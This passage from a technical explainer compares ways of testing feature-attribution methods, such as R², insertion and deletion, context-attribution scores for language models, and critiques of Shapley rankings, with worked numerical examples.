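$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(\hat v(S)-v(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-\bar v\big)^2}.$$

A perfect explanation has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average output gives 0. Butler and colleagues compute R² on 1,000 random masks per input.

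R² weights all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley regression gives most weight to the smallest and largest ones. Exact Shapley values can therefore have a very poor R². In the earlier four-feature game that outputs 1 only when all features are visible, each Shapley value is 1/4, so the attribution predicts 0.5 for every pair of features and 0.75 for every group of three, although the true output is 0 in both cases. Its R² is −3.3, and adding the best possible constant to the predictions only raises it to 0.

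Butler and colleagues compare their method with LASSO, a sparse linear regression, citing earlier tests in which SHAP explanations of long inputs had a negative R². Those SHAP values may have been poor estimates, but a negative R² doesn't prove it.

The software package shapr uses a different squared error. It estimates Shapley values under conditional removal and has to estimate each coalition's output first. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, compare ways of doing this by

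$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_{\text{coal}}}\sum_S\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f(x_n)-\hat v(S,x_n)\big)^2,$$

where f(xₙ) is the model's full prediction for row n. The true v(S) does not appear in the formula, but the criterion still ranks the methods correctly on average. Suppose that two equally likely flats look the same when only the district is visible, and that the model predicts 10 for one and 20 for the other. The correct conditional average is 15, which has a mean squared error of 25. An estimate of 17 has a mean squared error of 29. The difference of 4 is exactly the squared error of the estimate, (17 − 15)², and the remaining 25 is the same for every method.

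Jullum and colleagues name two drawbacks. First, the size of that fixed part is unknown, so the criterion can rank methods but cannot show how close the best one is to the truth. Second, it evaluates the estimated outputs rather than the Shapley values, and errors in the outputs can cancel. For example, if an estimate sets the flat's outputs for {1} and {2, 3} too high by the same amount, MSE_v rises but all three Shapley values stay correct. In a simulation study they cite, MSE_v had a roughly linear relationship with the mean absolute error of the Shapley values, so this cancellation may not matter much in practice. Neither finding shows how well a method identifies the top k features.

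### Tests that use only the order

Insertion and deletion start from a ranking. Insertion adds the features from the highest score to the lowest and averages the output along the way. Deletion removes them in the same order. With T_k for the top k features and B_k for the bottom k, Li and colleagues write them as

$$\text{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(T_k),\qquad \text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}v(B_k).$$

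A good ranking has a high insertion score, because the output rises early, and a low deletion score, because the output falls early. Top-k removal uses only one point on the deletion curve, measuring how much the output drops when the top k features are hidden. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls this drop comprehensiveness and pairs it with sufficiency, which is the drop when only the top k features stay visible and should be small.

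In the flat example, compare the scores (4, 5, 0) with (8, 1, 0). Both add up to 9. The infidelity in this table averages over the six ways of hiding one or two features:

| Test | Scores (4, 5, 0) | Scores (8, 1, 0) | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 3.17 | 5.83 | 1.61 |
| R² (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 6.33 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
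| Deletion (lower is better) | 4.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Drop after removing the top feature (higher is better) | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The scores (4, 5, 0) do better on infidelity and R², although they rank the district above floor area. The scores (8, 1, 0) greatly overstate the effect of floor area but have the correct order, so they do as well as the exact Shapley values on the other three tests.

Some tests depend on both the order and the size of the scores. In one family of tests for language models, each word stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keeps 2.4 of them on average, while one that gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keeps 0.6, even though both methods rank the words the same way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do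 better on such a test just by keeping more of the input, and proposes comparing methods at the same average retention probability.

### Tests on images

For images, a tester can sometimes replace the reference values with a known region. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark of Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) uses computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with questions about them. Because a program draws the pictures, the benchmark knows which pixels belong to the objects that a question is about. It has two scores:

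- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the correct region.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-ranked pixels as the region contains and measures what share of them lie inside it. This is Precision@k with k set to the size of the region.

Suppose a picture has six patches and the correct region covers the first two:

| | Patches inside the region | Patches outside the region | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
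|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation P | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Explanation Q | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Q has more of its attribution inside the region, but nearly all of that is on one patch, and a patch outside the region ranks second. P finds both correct patches but spreads 40 percent of its attribution over the background. Unlike MSE, mass accuracy doesn't depend on how the attribution is divided within the region, so moving all 0.75 to a single patch would not change Q's score.

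Both scores also assume that the model relies on the right objects. If a model answers correctly because of a cue in the background, an accurate explanation will highlight the background and score poorly on both.

A more recent image test found no disagreement between its two measures, R² and the area between the insertion and deletion curves. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) explain how two versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, score 200 captioned photographs. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs and computes the interactions from the trees. They used these two measures because each pair has about 60 to 72 patches and words, too many to enumerate every combination.

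With budgets between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls, ProxySHAP gave a better trade-off between computing time and curve area than ProxySPEX or the linear regression used in earlier work. Comparing the methods by R² led to a similar conclusion. An optional correction for the trees' remaining error made ProxySHAP about ten times slower here without improving the result. All three methods approximate the model's output with a fitted function, so a closer fit could well improve both measures. A comparison with methods that only rank features would be a harder test of whether the measures agree.

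### Tests on large language models

When a language model answers a question from a document, context attribution scores the parts of the document by their effect on the answer. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) hides random sets of sentences, records how probable the original answer remains, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade attributions in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sentences are removed. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they add up the scores of the visible sentences under each of many random masks, then calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual outputs.

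LDS is a rank correlation, but it compares the order of the outputs, not the features. The relative sizes of the scores still matter because they determine which sums are larger. With scores of 6, 2 and 1, the first sentence scores more than the other two combined, but with scores of 4, 3 and 2 it does not, though the order of the sentences is the same. Over the flat's eight coalitions, the scores (4, 5, 0) have an LDS of 0.80 and (8, 1, 0) have 0.99. The exact Shapley values get 0.98, slightly less than the badly scaled (8, 1, 0), which happen to reproduce more of the ties among the outputs. LDS therefore belongs to neither group, because it ignores the overall scale, as a ranking does, but can change when the relative sizes of the scores change.

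Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, report both measures for four methods, three language models and three datasets. Besides ContextCite, they tested AttriBoT, which approximates the effect of leaving out one segment at a time, TracLLM, which combines such effects with a search through long texts, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. The largest disagreement is for Qwen3-8B on TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset:

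| Method | LDS | Drop, top 1 | Drop, top 3 | Drop, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.96 | 61.7 | 107.9 | 120.0 |
| AttriBoT | 0.94 | 99.8 | 138.8 | 146.4 |
| TracLLM | 0.76 | 50.2 | 119.2 | 147.3 |
| TokenShapley | 0.56 | 49.8 | 113.9 | 140.3 |

ContextCite has the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the largest top-5 drop in only five. AttriBoT has the largest drop in three and TracLLM in one. In one combination, ContextCite ranks last by top-5 drop. Trinh and colleagues describe the two measures as giving similar rankings, and this holds for the weakest method, TokenShapley, which has the lowest LDS in all nine combinations and the smallest top-5 drop in eight. But someone choosing a method needs to know which is best, and the measures disagree on that in four of the nine combinations.

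Part of the explanation is that each measure resembles how one of the methods works. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random masking, and LDS tests how well a linear model predicts those effects. The top-1 drop measures the effect of leaving out one segment, which is what AttriBoT approximates. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores on the top-1 drop, because their top-ranked segment is the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

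For LLaMA3-8B on TyDiQA, AttriBoT's top-1 drop is 38.9, well below ContextCite's 64.2. Either AttriBoT's approximation is poor for this model or the methods were run differently, so the comparison may depend on such details as much as on the methods' underlying principles.

Trinh and colleagues also identify a problem that affects both measures. Removing a sentence from the document does not remove the same fact from the model's weights, so if the model learned the fact in training, its answer barely changes and the sentence gets a low score even though it supports the answer. To test this, they trained the models on some of the passages in a set of cybersecurity questions. The scores of the three methods that rely on log-probability shifted downwards, and the rankings before and after training had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.34 to 0.56. Infidelity, insertion and deletion would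 not detect this problem, because they too compare outputs with and without the text.

Their alternative counts correct answers. They measure what share of the accuracy gained from the full context remains with only the top k passages, and what share is lost when those passages are removed, then take the geometric mean of the two. If accuracy is 40 percent without context, 60 percent with all of it, 55 percent with only the top passages and 50 percent without them, the shares are 0.75 and 0.5 and the score is 0.61.

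TracLLM had the highest result in seven of nine combinations of model and k, but it never had the highest LDS on the other datasets. For LLaMA3-8B, nearly all the shares for three of the four methods are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the full context added very little accuracy. If so, a few questions could change which method has the highest result.

### When the best list depends on interactions

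ProxySPEX is designed for long inputs in which words or sentences work together. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and keeps the most important interactions, usually a few hundred. Butler and colleagues tested it with a size-based and an order-based measure on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
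| HotpotQA | Questions about several articles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO | Matching pictures and captions | CLIP | 60–85 patches and words |

On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 percent higher than LASSO's, and removing the features it selected changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those LASSO selected. The removal test allowed 8d·log₂(d) masks for d features, which is 16,384 for a text of 256 words. With that number of masks, the older method SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews. SPEX needs about ten times as many model calls as ProxySPEX to reach a similar R².

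In this removal test, ProxySPEX searches for the r features whose joint removal changes its predicted output most, which may not be the r features with the highest scores. For example, suppose an answer gains 1 point if sentences A and B are both visible and 0.6 points if sentence C is visible. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. Removing C, which has the highest value, lowers the answer's total by 0.6, but removing A lowers it by 1 because B adds nothing without A.

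Leave-one-out scores are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, so they lead to a better choice than the Shapley values when r = 1 but a worse one when r = 2. Removing A and B together causes a drop of only 1, while removing C and either of the others causes a drop of 1.6, and ranking by Shapley values selects such a pair. Which method scores better therefore depends on whether a benchmark reports only the top-1 drop or only the top-2 drop.

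Leave-one-out scores handle repeated information worse than Shapley values do. Chen and colleagues point out that if a document states a fact twice, removing either sentence alone changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero. A Shapley value also counts the coalitions in which the other copy is missing, so each copy gets a share of the credit. This difference matters when someone shortens a document by deleting the lowest-ranked sentences, because with leave-one-out scores they could delete both copies.

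### Whether Shapley values give the best order

Precision@k treats the Shapley ranking as correct. Li and colleagues, whose work on numerical errors in tree algorithms came up earlier, question this. They look for the set S of features that gives the highest output on its own and leaves the lowest output when removed:

$$\max_S\ D(S),\qquad D(S)=\tfrac12\big[v(S)-v(\text{all}\setminus S)\big].$$

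They describe this joint objective as closely related to optimising insertion and deletion together. The relation can be made exact. The bottom k features are what remains after removing the top d − k, so matching up the terms of the two sums gives

$$\text{Ins}-\text{Del}=\frac2d\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}D(T_k).$$

For the flat, ranking floor area first and the district second gives D values of 1 and 4. Two-thirds of their sum equals insertion minus deletion, 7 − 3.67. Insertion minus deletion is therefore proportional to the average of the joint objective over all list lengths, while Li and colleagues look for the single best set.

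Their Proposition 1 applies to every attribution that is linear in the game, including the Shapley value. If there are more than three features, two sets exist for which no rule based only on the attribution can, in the worst case, do better than a coin toss at telling which has the higher D. The proof uses a dimension count. A game has 2^d outputs but an attribution has only d scores, so many games share the same scores.

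A four-feature game shows what this means. Let the output be

- 2 for {1, 2} and −2 for {3, 4}
- −0.5 for {1}, {2}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}
- 0.5 for {3}, {4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}
- 0 for all other coalitions.

Every Shapley value is zero, but D is 2 for {1, 2} and −2 for {3, 4}. If we reverse the sign of every output, the Shapley values are still zero but {3, 4} becomes the best set, so we can't tell from the Shapley values which of the two games they came from.

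How often this happens depends on the interactions. D contains only the differences between complementary coalitions. As with paired sampling, splitting a two-feature bonus equally, as the Shapley value does, leaves those differences unchanged. In a game with no interactions among three or more features, therefore,

$$D(S)=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i\Big].$$

For every k, the k features with the highest Shapley values then maximise D among all sets of k features. By the identity above, the Shapley ranking also has the largest possible difference between insertion and deletion. The worst case in Proposition 1 cannot occur in such games, because the Shapley values determine D completely. That case requires interactions of three or more features, like those in the four-feature game.

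With such interactions, if the formula is within r of the true D for every set, the Shapley list loses at most 2r compared with the best list of the same length. The value of r is rarely known for a large input, but OddSHAP's large improvement on the Estate data suggests that higher-order interactions can matter even in small tables.

Proposition 2 describes the same limitation through a regression. An attribution method's top k features are the best set of size k for the additive rule that best fits the game by weighted least squares, with weights that depend on the method. They may not be the best set for the game itself, so if the additive rule fits poorly, the ranking may also be unreliable.

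### Optimising the order directly

TreeGrad-Ranker, the method Li and colleagues propose, tries to maximise the joint objective directly for models made of decision trees:

1. Give every feature a probability of 0.5 of being visible.
2. Calculate how the expected value of D would respond to a small increase in each probability.
3. Move each probability in the direction that raises D, keeping it between 0 and 1.
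4. Repeat (100 times in the experiments) and average the responses from step 2. These averages are the features' scores.

The first round alone gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all coalitions with equal weight. For the flat, the Banzhaf values are 5.25, 3.25 and 0.25. With the step size from the experiments, all three probabilities then jump to 1, and every later round gives 5.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The final scores are very close to those from the later rounds. They have the same order as the Shapley values but add up to about 9.5 instead of 9, so they would not be suitable for dividing a payment.

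Li and colleagues tested TreeGrad-Ranker on nine tabular datasets, with 200 predictions for each model. They compared it with the Banzhaf value, a greedy search and nine versions of the Shapley value that put different weights on small and large coalitions. They also compared it with whichever of the nine versions scored best on each prediction, which a user could identify only by running the test first. TreeGrad-Ranker still did significantly better on insertion. Li and colleagues call it "competitive" on deletion when they discuss the results, although they claim a significant improvement on both measures in the abstract.

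The version of the Shapley value with the best insertion score often did not have the best deletion score, so even two tests that use only the order of the features can favour different rankings. Proposition 1 does not apply to TreeGrad-Ranker because its scores are not linear in the game, but this does not guarantee a good ranking. Maximising an arbitrary set function is NP-hard, and a step-by-step search can stop at a local optimum. The evidence for the method is experimental and covers tree models with path-dependent removal.

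### An order that recovers the prediction

Kwon and Zou, in *WeightedSHAP* (2022), object to the equal weight that the Shapley value gives to coalitions of every size. Let Δⱼ be a feature's average effect when it joins a coalition of j − 1 others. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ₁ to Δ_d, whereas WeightedSHAP uses a weighted average and chooses the weights by a test. Kwon and Zou's test ranks features by absolute score and adds up how far the output with the top k features is from the full prediction:

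$$\text{AUP}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big|v(\text{all})-v(T_k)\big|.$$

Lower is better. Unlike insertion, this measure penalises an output that is too high as well as one that is too low.

One of their examples is a model that predicts 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5 and the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so the second feature ranks first by absolute score. But the expected prediction is 2.1 given only the first feature, which is 2.6 from the actual prediction, and −3.8 given only the second, which is 3.3 away, so the first feature should rank first under AUP.

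A user might not agree. The second feature at least gives the right sign for the prediction, and a loan applicant whose score fell just below zero would probably want to hear about the feature that lowered it. The example does show that recovering the prediction and explaining its difference from the average are separate aims.

In a simulation with 100 correlated features, Kwon and Zou measured both AUP and the error of the estimated scores:

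| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last effect only (Δ_d) | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The Shapley value was the easiest to estimate accurately but had the worst AUP. Estimation error measures how close each method's estimates are to its own exact values, so a benchmark based only on that error would have favoured the method with the least useful order, as measured by AUP.

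WeightedSHAP's advantage on AUP comes partly from how it chooses its weights. It tries several sets, including the equal weights of the Shapley value, and keeps the one with the lowest AUP, so it cannot do worse than the Shapley value on the data used for the choice. The accuracy of predictions made with only the top features is more independent evidence. On a dataset about aircraft noise, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, a level the Shapley ranking never reached. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of a good attribution, and they let users choose the weights with their own test.

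### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead, because they sometimes rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. One of their examples has two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With their free parameter set to 1, the model's outputs are:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
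|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 |

The prediction to explain is the first row. Once feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is, so Marques-Silva and colleagues call feature 2 irrelevant. The average output is 0 with no information, 1 given feature 1 alone, 2 given feature 2 alone and 1 given both, so the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. An estimator that computed these values exactly would rank the irrelevant feature first and have a Precision@1 of 1.

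A defender of Shapley values can answer that they divide the difference between this prediction and the average among the features. Learning that feature 2 equals 1 does raise the expected output from 0 to 2. Learning the value of feature 1 raises the expected output if we learn it first and lowers it if we learn it second, and the two effects cancel. Marques-Silva and colleagues ask instead which features are enough to determine the prediction. Their question is better for someone who wants to know what would have to change for a different result, and relying on the Shapley values in this example would lead that person to the wrong answer.

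The outputs of −5 and 3 also come from rows far from the prediction being explained, and they must balance exactly for feature 1 to get zero. An exact zero is therefore unlikely in practice, but this does not remove the objection, since a small imbalance would still leave feature 2 far ahead.

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley values but attribute the problem to the game used to compute them. They replace it with a game whose output is 1 if fixing the visible features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, the coalitions that guarantee the prediction are those containing feature 1, so the new Shapley values are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

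To see how much the change matters on real data, they used rank-biased overlap to compare the new game's rankings with those from the SHAP software. The average overlap was 0.84 on the small Iris dataset, 0.37 on Adult, 0.05 on an insurance dataset with 85 features and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. In these tests, the two games usually produce different top features, but these differences are errors in SHAP only if the new game is the right one.

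The new rankings also have a weakness, because the software looks for counterexamples only in a sample of inputs, as checking every possible input would take too long. For the digits, it used about 2,930 sampled images of 784 pixels each. With so few images, a small group of pixels can seem to guarantee the prediction merely because no sampled image contradicts it.
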